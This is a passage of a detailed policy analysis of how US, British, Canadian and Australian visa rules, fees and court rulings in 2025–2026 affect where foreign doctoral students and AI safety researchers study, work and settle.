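Britain did the opposite in April 2012, when it closed a route that had let foreign graduates stay for two years without a sponsor. It opened a similar one, the Graduate route, in July 2021. The number of new Indian students roughly halved around the time of the closure, while the number from China, whose graduates are less likely to stay and work, kept growing. After the government announced in 2019 that it would restore post-study work, study visas for Indians roughly quadrupled in three years.

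The contrast between India and China suggests that the permit mattered, but this evidence is weaker than that from the American studies. Britain was also closing bogus colleges in the early 2010s, and the rupee was losing value. During the later boom, Australia kept its borders closed to most foreign students for nearly two years, which probably sent some of them to Britain. Much of the growth was in one-year taught master's degrees, so it is a poor guide to what doctoral students would do.

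Under rules announced in October 2025, graduates with a bachelor's or master's degree who apply for Britain's Graduate route from 1 January 2027 will be able to stay for 18 months instead of two years. The change doesn't affect people with doctorates. Canada and Australia have tightened their rules too.

| Country | Post-study permit for a new doctoral graduate in computer science | Recent or proposed change |
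|---|---|---|
| United States | One year, plus a two-year STEM extension | Proposed charge of $100,000 for all three years |
| Britain | Three years | Cut to 18 months for other graduates from January 2027 |
| Canada | Up to three years | Field-of-study test since November 2024, with an exemption for university degrees |
| Australia | Three years | Cut in July 2024 from as many as six |

The British, Canadian and Australian permits let graduates work for almost any employer or be self-employed, whereas the American STEM extension requires an employer. Canada caps the number of foreign students it admits, but since January 2026 it has exempted master's and doctoral students at public universities. For doctoral students in Berkeley, Oxford and Toronto, the permits are about equally long, but the American one is much less secure.

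### The four-year limit on student visas

In July 2026 DHS published a rule that would have made an American doctorate harder to plan. From 15 September, it would have replaced duration of status, which lets students stay until they finish, with a fixed period of up to four years. The median doctoral student takes nearly six years, according to Brookings' *What does the new duration of status rule mean for international students*, so a typical student would have needed the government's permission to finish, rather than an extension from an official at her own university.

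She could have kept studying for up to 240 days while USCIS considered her application, but would have had to stop if the decision took longer. USCIS was already taking at least six months to decide such cases, and DHS expected the rule to add more than 400,000 applications a year. She would also have needed permission to follow her supervisor to another university.

The rule kept OPT, but many graduates would have had to apply for a longer stay as well as for permission to work. Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026) warned employers that this could delay graduates' first jobs. UC Merced's *I am a current F-1 student and want to file for OPT* explains that students already in the country could avoid the extra application if they applied for OPT by 18 March 2027. The requirement would therefore have mostly affected newer students.

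A federal judge struck the limit down in November 2026. A successful appeal would restore it, and an applicant who expects to graduate in 2033 may well take that into account.

### The proposed fee for OPT

The government has also proposed a fee that could end OPT for most people. In March 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) confirmed that it was reviewing whether the programme served the country's labour-market, tax and security interests, according to The PIE News' *US launches re-evaluation of OPT* (2026). In October, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for any later OPT, which the university would have to pay before it could recommend the student.

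For a doctoral graduate who uses all three years, the calculation is:

$70,000 (first year) + $30,000 (STEM extension) = $100,000, or about $33,300 a year

If she had also used OPT for an internship during her degree, her university would apparently owe $130,000, because the internship would count as her initial OPT and each later stage would cost another $30,000. The proposed fees are for OPT, so students would have a strong reason to use Curricular Practical Training for internships instead.

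DHS wants the fee to reduce fraud, protect American workers and make universities more selective. *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that students should have to "justify their worth to employers". DHS had found more than 10,000 OPT participants working for "highly suspect employers", some of which gave a private home as the workplace of hundreds of students. That is about 3% of participants, according to the Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), which argues that DHS could bar such employers instead.

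Universities could rarely cover the fee from what they earn on a student. *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (Shen, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce's response to the proposal, cites research showing that universities typically net about $13,700 a year on a foreign master's student and $23,000 on a foreign undergraduate. A two-year master's therefore yields about $27,400 and a four-year bachelor's about $92,000, both less than the $100,000 fee. A doctoral student in computer science usually brings in no surplus, because her department or her supervisor's grant covers her tuition and stipend.

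Employers might pay the fee instead, but Shen notes that DHS has not explained how a university would recover the money from them. If universities could recover it, the fee would be harder for a small safety organisation to afford than for a leading AI company, as with the H-1B charge.

DHS assumes that the fee would not reduce the number of STEM graduates on OPT at all, reasoning that $100,000 for three years is better value than $70,000 for one. Shen points out that this is hard to reconcile with the aim of having universities recommend fewer people. Among F-1 students who graduate, 54% use OPT, and 67% of those with doctorates do. DHS plays down the importance of OPT by noting that only about 20% of F-1 students used it in 2024, but that figure includes students who are years from graduating.

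The Institute for Progress expects the fee to reduce participation in OPT by 23% to 99%, based on a study of how students and employers respond to the program's cost. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows who would end up paying. Even so, the estimate casts doubt on the assumption that the fee would have no effect. In the institute's survey, current and recent STEM students said they would be 40% to 82% less likely to try to stay. The institute opposes the fee, and survey respondents have a reason to exaggerate, so the true fall could be smaller.

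Some doctoral graduates could avoid the fee. About 11% already go straight from a student visa to an H-1B, and universities can sponsor them outside the lottery. The fee would therefore push some graduates from companies and non-profits towards postdoctoral jobs. The fee also applies only to F-1 students, so universities could admit more doctoral students on the J-1, which has its own post-study work permission. Some of those students would later have to spend two years in their home countries.

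Public comments closed on 9 November, and DHS had not issued a final rule by early December. It must consider the comments before publishing a rule with a starting date (Fragomen, *United States*, 2026). The courts may then have to decide whether the fee is lawful. Shen argues that the fee is a tax, which only Congress can impose, because it is unrelated to the cost of running OPT and the money would go into general government funds.

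### Falling enrolment and the "Brain Freeze" projection

Foreign enrolment had begun to fall before either proposal could affect it. The number of new international students at American colleges fell by 17% in autumn 2025, according to a survey of more than 800 institutions by the Institute of International Education. Including continuing students, the number of international graduate students fell by 12%, while the number of international undergraduates rose by 2%. Brookings also reports a 20% drop in international applications.

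These figures combine students who could not come with students who no longer wanted to. In spring 2025 the government stopped scheduling new student-visa interviews for about three weeks, and in June it banned or restricted entry from 19 countries. Most international graduate students are taking master's degrees, so the 12% fall in graduate enrolment may not reflect an equal fall in doctoral students.

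*Brain Freeze* gives the most detailed projection of a long decline. Clemens and colleagues assume that ending duration of status, abolishing OPT and favouring senior workers in the H-1B lottery would together reduce the number of foreigners graduating in STEM subjects by a third, and that the number would stay there. They chose one third as a cautious figure after looking at two surveys, and did not estimate it from students' past behaviour.

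One survey asked 611 prospective students how likely they were to enrol in the United States. The average answer was 67%, which fell to 57% if duration of status ended and to 48% if OPT ended. The other survey covered 1,039 foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers already in the country, most of them in STEM. Of these, 49% said they would not have enrolled without duration of status, and 54% said they would not have enrolled without OPT. Neither survey used a random sample, and respondents could say they would have gone elsewhere without having to act on it.

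The projection itself is simple arithmetic. Foreign-born people with American doctorates make up 34.6% of the country's STEM workers with doctorates. If universities had produced a third fewer of them for 20 years, and the same proportion had stayed, the doctoral STEM workforce would be smaller by:

34.6% × ⅓ ≈ 11.5%

The loss across all degree levels would be 6.2%. Clemens and colleagues estimate that this would make the American economy $240 billion to $481 billion a year smaller after a decade.

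The calculation assumes that nobody fills the gap. Clemens and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the number of STEM graduates on OPT rose sixfold between 2008 and 2019, with no lasting fall in the number of H-1B workers arriving from abroad. That number should have dropped if foreign graduates had been taking places from workers trained overseas. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. It also concerns jobs after graduation, so it does not show whether a university would leave a funded doctoral place empty.

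They also model the end of OPT on its own, with no fall in enrolment. They assume that half the graduates who now move from OPT to a work visa would find another way to get one. The share of foreign STEM graduates who start work in the country straight after their degrees would fall from 77.8% to 31.2%, and the number who stay long term would fall by 35%. This scenario may be closer to the effect of the proposed fee, which O'Brien expects to "essentially destroy" OPT.

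Of the three policies behind the one-third scenario, only the change to the H-1B lottery is in force. The courts have blocked the plan to end duration of status, and the effort to restrict OPT is now a proposal to charge a fee. A fall of a third is therefore possible, but the scenario is not a forecast.

### What this means for doctoral students in AI

Non-citizens earned 59% of American doctorates in AI-related fields in 2022, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates*. People on temporary visas earned about 1,500 of the 2,595 computing doctorates awarded in 2024. If their number fell by a third and nobody replaced them, American universities would award about 500 fewer computing doctorates a year, a 19% drop.

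The real loss would probably be smaller, because the number of doctoral students depends on how many a department can fund and supervise, not on how many apply. If a fifth of the roughly 29,000 international applications to North American computing doctorates disappeared, more than 23,000 would remain, plus over 6,000 from domestic applicants. Master's programmes are different because most of their students pay, so a university that loses applicants has less reason to offer as many places. This may be why longer OPT had clearer effects on bachelor's and master's students than on doctoral students.

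Departments have more trouble replacing a student when the government refuses her visa late in the admissions process. A department that loses an applicant in January can make an offer to someone else, but if a consulate refuses her visa in August, perhaps under Proclamation 10043, the department may have to leave her place empty for a year.

Even if every place is filled, the students may be less able, because the strongest applicants have the most offers from other countries. Some evidence comes from 2004, when the H-1B cap fell sharply but citizens of five countries, including Canada and Singapore, had access to similar visas that never ran out. Kato and Sparber (2013) found that the SAT scores of students from other countries fell relative to those of students from these five. Those students were undergraduates, but a doctoral applicant with offers from both Stanford and Cambridge has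 at least as much choice.

Doctoral funding may also make visa rules more important. Olympiad participants from poorer countries who did not apply to American universities mostly blamed cost, not the immigration climate. A doctoral student with a stipend and free tuition does not have that problem, so the risk of having to leave afterwards could matter more to her. But she may care most about working with a particular supervisor. Few universities have a group working on AI control or interpretability, and an applicant set on one of those subjects might accept a worse visa to join such a group.

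Post-study work rules probably affect where people with AI doctorates work more than where they train. Two thirds of foreign doctoral graduates use OPT, and a $100,000 charge would affect them regardless of how they paid for their studies.

But many safety researchers never get a doctorate. Only about 8% of applicants to MATS's summer 2026 cohort seem to have had one, though that figure may be too low. People who go from a master's in machine learning to a safety fellowship are much more like the students in the OPT studies than doctoral students are. They are also more likely than doctoral students to have paid for their own degrees, and so to need a job in the country to recover the cost.

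## Do work visas, fees and green-card queues change who comes and who stays?

Leading AI researchers who settle in the United States mostly stay, but the country seems to be gaining far fewer new ones. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still worked at American institutions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States is 89% below its 2017 level and fell 80% in the last year alone. Both figures cover AI in general, and safety researchers are a small part of each group.

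### The researchers who stayed

All 100 researchers had a paper at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of the 87 who remained in 2025, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral jobs. Of the other 13, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three had gone elsewhere. If they left at a steady rate, about 2.3% of those remaining left each year (0.87^(1/6) ≈ 0.977). The 87 stayed through a period when Chinese researchers faced long delays in renewing visas and the government brought spying cases that often collapsed.

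The result is a weaker test of visa policy than it seems. The sample included only researchers who were already in the United States and publishing at a leading conference, so it left out anyone whom a consulate had refused. Sheehan and Zhuang also do not report who had a green card or citizenship. Some of the established researchers presumably did, and a change to the H-1B would not affect them.

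Retention is a little lower among foreign doctoral graduates in general. About three quarters of those who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023, roughly five years later, according to the National Science Foundation, as cited in National Immigration Forum's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*. The figure follows people from graduation, when many decide whether to leave, while the NeurIPS authors had often passed that point. It also predates the restrictions of 2025 and 2026.

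### What the 89% fall measures

Stanford HAI takes its migration figures from Zeki, a data company that identifies people through their AI papers, data repositories and models. The chart apparently shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), although the headline is about people moving to the United States. US net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month averages and seem to be people per month, since each value is a multiple of one-twelfth. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 AI authors and inventors in 2022 and 312 in 2025.

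Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals hold steady. If 5,000 people arrive in a year and 1,100 leave, the gain is 3,900. If departures then rise to 4,700 while arrivals stay the same, the gain shrinks to 300. Stanford HAI counted about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. If an extra 1.6% of them left each year, that alone would account for the whole fall in net flow since 2022, even though nearly all of them would still be staying.

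The data also cover a different population from the one Sheehan and Zhuang followed, because Zeki leaves out talent in China. The net flows of the 21 countries in the chart add up to almost zero in 2025, which suggests that the data cover little besides moves among those countries. A Tsinghua graduate who joins a laboratory at Berkeley probably does not count as an arrival, and her return to Beijing would not count as a departure.

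Recent visa policy cannot explain the whole decline. An 80% fall in the last year implies a net flow of about 130 people a month in 2024, already 60% below the peak. That was before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and before the $100,000 charge on H-1B petitions came that September. The latest fall may also be exaggerated, because Zeki finds people through their published work and may be slow to notice recent moves. The United States still gained more people than any other country in the chart.

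### Why high retention can hide a shrinking inflow

A country can keep nearly all its foreign researchers and still end up with fewer of them. Their number changes from one year to the next as follows:

N(next year) = N × (1 − d) + A

The number of foreign researchers in a country can fall even if the stay rate doesn't change, because it also depends on how many arrive. If a country has 10,000 foreign researchers and 2.3% leave each year, the rate among the NeurIPS authors, then 1,000 arrivals would increase the total by 770 in a year, while 200 arrivals would reduce it by 30.

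The damage from fewer arrivals therefore builds slowly. If nobody arrived, 79% of the original 10,000 would still be there after ten years, leaving aside retirement and death. Fewer arrivals would affect the size of the AI safety field sooner than that of most sciences, because the field is young and many of its researchers joined in the last few years.

### New doctorates have begun to leave faster

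Retention may now be falling among new graduates. The American Institute of Physics surveyed people who earned physics doctorates at American universities in the 2024–25 academic year. *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 29% of the non-citizens had left the country by the following winter, nearly double the share a year earlier. That increase was the largest in a single year since 1997.

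The survey had no question about why graduates left, but American citizens provide a rough comparison because they need no visa to stay. The share of citizens who left rose from 9% to 12% or 13%. Among non-citizens the rise was about 14 percentage points, so roughly ten points may come from something specific to foreigners. Visa rules are an obvious candidate, but cuts to science funding may also have affected foreign graduates more, and some other countries were recruiting scientists from the United States.

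Dan Gross, a Duke University economist quoted by Zhang, notes that the share leaving has come close to this level before and wants another year or two of data. The survey also covers graduates only about six months after their degrees, and some who left may return. If they do not, fewer than 71% of the foreign graduates of 2025 will be in the country after five years, below the three quarters found for earlier graduates across science and engineering.

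AI graduates have probably not left at the same rate, since physics depends more on government grants and new machine-learning PhDs can choose among many private employers. The finding still matters for the supply of safety researchers because some of them, including Ryan Kidd of MATS, trained as physicists.

The share of early-career biomedical researchers in American universities who expected to leave the country also rose, from 7% to 28% between October 2024 and March 2025, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research study that Zhang cites. The physics figures are better evidence, because many researchers who expect to leave may stay.

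### Green-card queues

The best causal evidence on who stays comes from green-card waits. Because the US caps the number of green cards for each country of birth, graduates from China and India wait much longer than classmates from smaller countries. The economists Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie used this difference to study the effect of delays on foreigners with American STEM doctorates in a 2020 paper. Each year of delay lowered the share of Chinese graduates who stayed by 2.4 percentage points. Indian graduates who faced a wait of at least five and a half years were 8.9 percentage points less likely to stay.

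These effects are large enough to matter, but most people stayed despite the queue. If the estimate for Chinese graduates holds for longer waits, a five-year delay would cause about 12 in 100 of them to leave. Waits for Indians have since grown too far beyond those in the study to extend the estimate safely.

Kahn and MacGarvie also found that graduates were more likely to leave as science grew stronger in their home countries. China's AI laboratories have become much stronger, so the same queue may now lead more people to leave than it did twenty years ago.

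The strongest AI researchers have some protection, since people of extraordinary ability can petition for themselves in a separate green-card category. That may be one reason so few of the NeurIPS authors left. A 2020 CSET survey of recent graduates from leading American AI doctoral programmes likewise found that those working in the United States generally planned to stay. Such surveys are less useful for explaining why graduates leave, because only a minority do and so few of the answers come from them.

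The queue also makes other rules more important, because a researcher must keep a valid temporary visa while she waits. A worker on an H-1B or O-1 who loses her job now generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed to abolish this grace period. For an Icelander, the risk of having to leave after losing a job might last two years, until she gets a green card, while for an Indian colleague it could last most of her career. Abolishing the grace period would make joining a new safety organisation with one year of funding much riskier for the Indian researcher.

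Some employers can no longer sponsor workers for green cards in the usual way. Before most companies can sponsor a worker, the Department of Labor must certify that no suitable American is available. ABIL's *Immigration Insider* (2026), a lawyers' newsletter, reports that on 8 October 2026 the department stopped accepting or processing applications for this certification from Microsoft, Adobe and six IT services firms. Vice President J. D. Vance said the suspension would last "as long as it needs to". A Microsoft researcher who is nearing the H-1B's six-year limit without a green-card application may therefore have to change employers, qualify for a green-card category that needs no certification, or leave the country.

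The Trump administration paused immigrant visas, which people applying for green cards from abroad need to enter as permanent residents. After a court order, the State Department told its consulates on 10 September 2026 that the pause had ended and that they should reconsider the applications they had refused because of it.

### The $100,000 charge as an experiment

The charge that Trump imposed in September 2025 was close to a natural experiment because it applied to some H-1B workers and not others. Employers had to pay if the worker was outside the United States and had no valid H-1B visa. They did not have to pay to renew a visa, or to move a foreign graduate from a student visa to an H-1B if USCIS approved the change while the graduate was in the country. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, USCIS set out these distinctions only in October, a month after the charge began.

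Suppose a safety organisation in Berkeley wanted to hire two interpretability researchers, one finishing a doctorate at Stanford and the other at Oxford. It would owe a $100,000 fee for the Oxford graduate, but not for the Stanford graduate if she changed her visa status while in the United States. USCIS said that national-interest exemptions would be "extraordinarily rare", and an employer seeking one had to show, among other things, that no American was available for the job.

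Recruitment from abroad fell. Between September 2025 and May 2026, American consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions than in the same months a year earlier, according to government statistics cited by the National Immigration Forum. Only about 700 people paid the fee before a court struck it down, according to an analysis by the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, as reported by ABIL.

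The 91% fall measures how easily employers could avoid the $100,000 charge as much as how highly they valued foreign workers. Employers could hire someone already in the country without paying it, wait for the courts to rule, or use another visa. The fall therefore doesn't show that almost no employer thought a foreign worker was worth $100,000. Nor does it necessarily contradict Borjas, whose model suggests that demand might barely fall at such a price.

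USCIS still received enough petitions to fill all 85,000 capped places for fiscal year 2027. The charge probably shifted places from people abroad to foreign graduates of American universities. Among prospective safety researchers, that would help a foreign student at Berkeley and hurt an equally good one at Cambridge or Bangalore. The shift would also fit the wider pattern of high retention and fewer arrivals.

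Entries to the H-1B lottery also fell by 38%, from 343,981 to 211,600. *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) cites these USCIS figures from Business Insider. If every entrant had an equal chance and one were selected for each place, the odds of selection would have risen from 25% to 40%. The lottery now favours higher wage levels, but fewer competitors should have helped applicants at every level.

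Nobody can say how much of the 38% fall the charge caused. The wage-weighted lottery began in the same season and gave employers with low-paid jobs another reason not to enter. In February 2026 the data-gathering organisation TRAC predicted that both changes would reduce participation. Employers who cut jobs for other reasons would also have entered fewer people. A better test would compare the fall among workers abroad with the fall among students already in the country, at the same wage level.

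### Filings by AI companies

The leading AI companies seemed to want more foreign workers after the charge, while larger technology companies seemed to want fewer. Munis compared certified H-1B applications in the first quarter of 2026 with those a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from roughly 10 to nearly 60, OpenAI's more than tripled, and Nvidia's rose by 19% to about 765. Applications fell steeply at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and by less at Meta and Apple.

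Munis attributes the split to money. A charge of $100,000 per worker is a serious expense for a company that sponsors thousands of workers, but a minor one for a laboratory competing for a few hundred elite researchers. This fits the earlier argument that selection by price favours rich AI companies over safety non-profits, but the filings are poor evidence for that argument because they don't show who paid.

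A certified application is an employer's wage declaration that the Department of Labor has approved. It does not mean that USCIS has granted a visa or that anyone has moved to the United States. Nvidia's total includes promoted staff and people transferring from other employers as well as new recruits. Nvidia had more certified applications in one quarter than the number of people nationwide who paid the charge, so most of its applications cannot have involved a payment.

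An employer may file this declaration no more than six months before a job begins, and lottery winners normally start on 1 October. Applications certified between January and March would therefore mostly be for other people, such as H-1B workers changing employers. When Anthropic hires an engineer who already has an H-1B at Google, it needs a new application but does not owe the $100,000 fee. The growth at Anthropic and OpenAI may partly reflect researchers moving between American companies, which does not add to the country's AI workforce.

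Both companies were also expanding fast, and might have filed more applications without the charge. The rise from 10 to 60 is large in percentage terms but is only 50 applications. The totals do not separate safety researchers from people who build more powerful models, sell software or manage data centres. They are consistent with the charge not having stopped rich laboratories from hiring foreigners, but we cannot conclude from them that it helped those laboratories at the expense of anyone else.

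### Which rules are in force

Courts have disagreed about the $100,000 charge. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it against a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities. The judge relied on a law that lets presidents suspend the entry of foreigners whose admission they consider harmful to the country. That decision is under appeal.

A federal judge in Boston reached the opposite conclusion on 8 June 2026. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Sorokin (2026) ruled for 20 states that had sued, holding that the fee was a tax Congress had not authorised and that the agencies had broken the law by imposing it without first asking for public comments. The ruling was soon put on hold, and by 12 June USCIS could collect the fee again, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000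 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026).

On 24 July the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let Sorokin's decision take effect nationwide by refusing to suspend it during the government's appeal. The court refused because the government had not made a strong case that it would win, as Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision Striking Down $100,000 H-1B* (2026) explains. It has not yet upheld the decision, although some accounts say it has. The two sides were due to finish their written arguments on 16 October, according to NPZ Law Group's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again*.

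In September, Trump nevertheless extended the charge until 21 September 2027. On 30 September, a federal judge in California blocked the agencies from enforcing the original charge or the extension until they had completed the normal rulemaking process. DHS has suspended collection while the cases continue, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, last updated on 23 November.

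The government could satisfy the California judge by publishing a proposal, considering comments and issuing a rule. Sorokin's main objection would remain, because only Congress has the power to tax and an agency cannot give itself that power.

DHS has proposed a separate fee that would affect many more AI researchers. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap, whether the worker is abroad or already in the United States, so companies could no longer avoid paying by hiring foreign graduates of American universities. Cap-exempt employers, such as universities, would not pay the new fee, although the $100,000 charge had applied to them when they recruited from abroad. The proposal would reverse part of the present incentive, because a university could hire an Oxford graduate without the fee but a start-up would have to pay it for a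 Stanford graduate.

DHS expects the fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The figure matches:

85,000 × $103,265 ≈ $8.78 billion

So the estimate apparently assumes that employers would still fill every place. The National Foundation for American Policy argues that the estimate is $6.1 billion too high. That would leave about $2.7 billion in fees for some 26,000 workers, who would fill fewer than a third of the places. If the foundation is right, the fee would leave most of the cap unused, which the $100,000 charge did not do. The foundation's own estimate also depends on how employers would respond, and only 700 people had paid a similar charge.

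The law allows DHS to set immigration fees high enough to cover the cost of the service. Since processing one H-1B petition does not cost $103,265, DHS argues that the fee can help pay for the whole immigration system, including work by other departments. AIP calls this a novel reading of the law and expects a court challenge.

The table gives the position in early December 2026, except where it names an earlier date.

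| Measure | Meaning for a foreign AI researcher | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 charge | Her employer pays if it recruits her from abroad | Extended to September 2027, but courts have blocked it |
| $103,265 fee | A company that needs a capped place for her pays, wherever she lives | Proposal; comments closed on 24 September |
| Wage-weighted lottery | A job at a higher wage level gives her better odds | In force since February 2026 |
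| Higher prevailing wages | Her employer may have to raise its offer | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
| End of the 60-day grace period | She may have to leave as soon as she loses her job | Proposal; comments closed on 10 November |
| Order on layoffs | Officials consider whether her employer has recently laid off similar Americans | Trump signed it in September 2026 |
| Pause on immigrant visas | Consulates refused green-card applicants abroad | Ended after a court order |

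The wage-weighted lottery is the one large change to H-1B selection that has survived so far, and the Department of Labor's wage proposal could make it stricter. If the department raised the salary needed for each wage level, a job could lose lottery entries without any change in pay, so a non-profit's offer that now gets three entries might get two. The effect also depends on location, because the same salary can qualify for a higher wage level in a cheaper city than in San Francisco, where many safety jobs are.

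The layoffs order may create trouble for large AI companies because it directs officials to consider whether an employer has laid off comparable American workers in the past year or plans to do so. Cyrus Mehta, an immigration lawyer quoted by ABIL, doubts that the government can refuse petitions on that ground alone, because Congress applied its own rules on layoffs only to certain employers. But he expects officials to use the order to examine petitions more closely. If they do, a safety researcher may face more questions if the company has cut other researchers, but should have little trouble if it has recently cut only sales staff.

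State governments can restrict hiring too. In January 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred the state's public universities from sponsoring new H-1B workers without written permission from the Texas Workforce Commission, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A foreign researcher with an offer from the University of Texas may therefore not get a visa, even though her employer is exempt from both the federal cap and the proposed fee.

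## Do other countries' points-based and talent visas draw the people the United States turns away?

American visa limits have pushed some skilled workers to other countries, and two good studies measure the effect. Both cover years when Canada's points system was much easier for a young computer scientist to qualify under than it is now. Britain is currently more open than Canada to someone with a doctorate from a famous university, and it has far more AI safety jobs than any other country outside the United States.

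A hypothetical applicant can show how the systems treat an AI researcher. She is 28 and unmarried, with a doctorate in machine learning from Stanford. She has worked in California for a year on OPT and has lost the H-1B lottery. She speaks excellent English but no French, and has no job offer anywhere.

### Canada

Canada chooses most of its skilled permanent residents through Express Entry. She would first have to qualify for one of three immigration programmes, which for her means at least a year of skilled work. She would then join a pool of candidates, whom the immigration department (IRCC) ranks by a score out of 1,200. It periodically invites those at the top to apply. The points below come from IRCC's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria*, as revised on 3 November 2026.

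| Factor | Her points |
|---|---|
| Age 28 | 110 |
| Doctorate | 150 |
| Top marks in English reading, writing, speaking and listening | 136 |
| Canadian work experience or a high-wage job offer | 0 |
| Doctorate combined with strong English | 50 |
| One year of foreign work combined with strong English | 25 |
| **Total** | **471** |

She gets no points for her publications or for what she studied. Two more years of work would add 25 points, but she would lose five for turning 30. That would bring her to 491, the highest score she could reach without French, a job offer or some tie to Canada.

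Whether 471 is enough depends on the type of round, because most invitations now go to particular groups. These are the lowest scores that received an invitation in recent rounds, from Singh's *Latest Express Entry Draw On November 25 Issues 6,000 ITAs* (2026) and, for the STEM round, ImmigCanada's *Express Entry Draw #456* (2026).

| Round | Lowest score | Could she take part? |
|---|---|---|
| French speakers, 25 November | 401 | No |
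| Canadian Experience Class, 15 October | 519 | No, it requires a year of skilled work in Canada |
| STEM occupations, 26 November | 547 | Probably not, because most AI jobs are not on the list |
| Provincial nominees, 23 November | 673 | Only if a province nominated her, which would add 600 points |

The STEM round was the first in over two years, and it offered only 600 places. A larger round would still have done little for AI, because in February 2025 the government removed 19 occupations from the STEM list, including data scientists, software engineers and mathematicians, according to *Do you qualify for Express Entry’s new STEM category?* (Rodrigues, 2025). The list includes insurance agents and cybersecurity specialists. A researcher who attacks models to find their weaknesses might claim to be a cybersecurity specialist, but she would still be 76 points short.

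The last general round, open to anyone in the pool, was in April 2024. Since then, people with neither Canadian experience nor a provincial nomination have had to fit one of the favoured categories (Shank and Moosapeta, 2026, *Canada will prioritize three new occupational categories for permanent residence*). The largest category is for French speakers, who received 16,000 invitations in three rounds between mid-October and late November. If she learned French to an upper-intermediate level, her score would rise to 533, which is 132 points more than she would have needed in the latest French round, so learning French may help an AI researcher immigrate more than publishing another paper would.

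Her other option is to find a university post first. In 2026 Canada created a category for researchers with a year of Canadian experience. Until November it covered professors, lecturers, and teaching and research assistants. The government then removed the assistants but began to count academic work paid through stipends or grants, which helps postdoctoral researchers (IRCC's *Express Entry updates make it easier for top researchers to continue contributing* (2026)). A year as a postdoc in Toronto would raise her score to 524, or higher if the government classed the job as high-wage. That score would just have met the October cutoff for people with Canadian experience, though the cutoff may change now that the points have changed. A safety researcher at a Canadian non-profit could not use the researchers' category but could compete in the Canadian Experience Class.

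### Australia

Australia's points test has a pass mark of 65, but passing it only allows a person to express interest in a visa. The government then invites whom it wants. She would score:

30 (age) + 20 (English) + 20 (doctorate) + 10 (no partner) = 80

Her year in California earns her no points, because overseas work counts only from the third year (ThinkVisa, *Points Table for Australia Skilled Migration (subclass 189, 190, 491)*). She would also need a professional body to assess her skills before she could enter the pool.

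Australia's Skilled Independent visa (subclass 189) grants permanent residence without sponsorship by an employer or nomination by a state government. The government advertises it with the slogan "No nomination. No limits" on Smart Move Australia's *Subclass 189*. In practice, most successful applicants for points-tested visas in 2026 have 85 to 95 points or more, according to the migration agency Onederland's *Table Points for Australian PR through Skilled Migration Visa*. Cut-offs differ by occupation, so 80 points might be enough in some rounds, but an applicant could not count on it. The government has also allocated fewer places to points-tested visas for 2026–27, Norton (2026) reports in *Points-tested visas and international students*.

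A state can nominate her for another permanent visa, which adds 5 points, or for a provisional regional visa, which adds 15. The regional visa would bring her to 95 points and give her a good chance, but she would have to live outside Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane, and she would find very little AI safety research in the rest of the country. Australia's talent visa, the National Innovation visa, is for people with an internationally recognised record. It would suit her better in five years' time, as would the American O-1.

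AI research does not seem to be a priority for Australian visa officers. The Department of Home Affairs' *Migration reform to end rorts and bring in the skills Australia needs* (2026) describes the government's updated instructions on which skilled applications to process first, and it names healthcare, construction, education, law enforcement, defence, resources, agriculture, aquaculture and fishing.

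### Britain

The High Potential Individual (HPI) visa requires little more than a recent degree from an eligible university. The government lists eligible institutions based on international rankings, and applicants must have graduated from one of them in the past five years. British universities are excluded because their graduates have their own post-study work permit. A recent Stanford graduate qualifies, unless the yearly limit of 8,000 applications has been reached, but an equally good researcher from an unlisted university does not.

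With a doctorate she could stay for three years. According to the University of Cambridge, she could take almost any job, look for one, or be self-employed. She could therefore live on a research grant or join a three-person safety organisation that has no sponsor licence. But she could hold the visa only once and could not extend it. To stay longer she would have to switch, most likely to a Skilled Worker visa with a sponsor or to the Global Talent visa.

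The Global Talent visa can lead to permanent residence, and the expert endorsement it requires depends on her work rather than her university. Applicants who already hold an approved academic post, fellowship or research grant can get endorsed quickly. Without one, she would need a full review of her publications and letters, and a new graduate's chances are hard to predict. She could sensibly arrive on the HPI visa, do two years of good research in London, and then apply for Global Talent with a stronger record.

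The table compares the main charges and waiting times for the four routes. It leaves out language tests, medical examinations and, for Australia, the skills assessment.

| Route | Main charges | Time | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Express Entry | C$1,590 | About six months after an invitation | No invitation |
| Australia, subclass 189 | About A$4,900 | Up to two years in the pool, then some months | Possible, but below the usual score |
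| Britain, HPI | £4,237 for three years | About three weeks from abroad | Visa granted |
| Britain, Global Talent | £3,871 for three years | Up to about eleven weeks | Depends on the reviewers |

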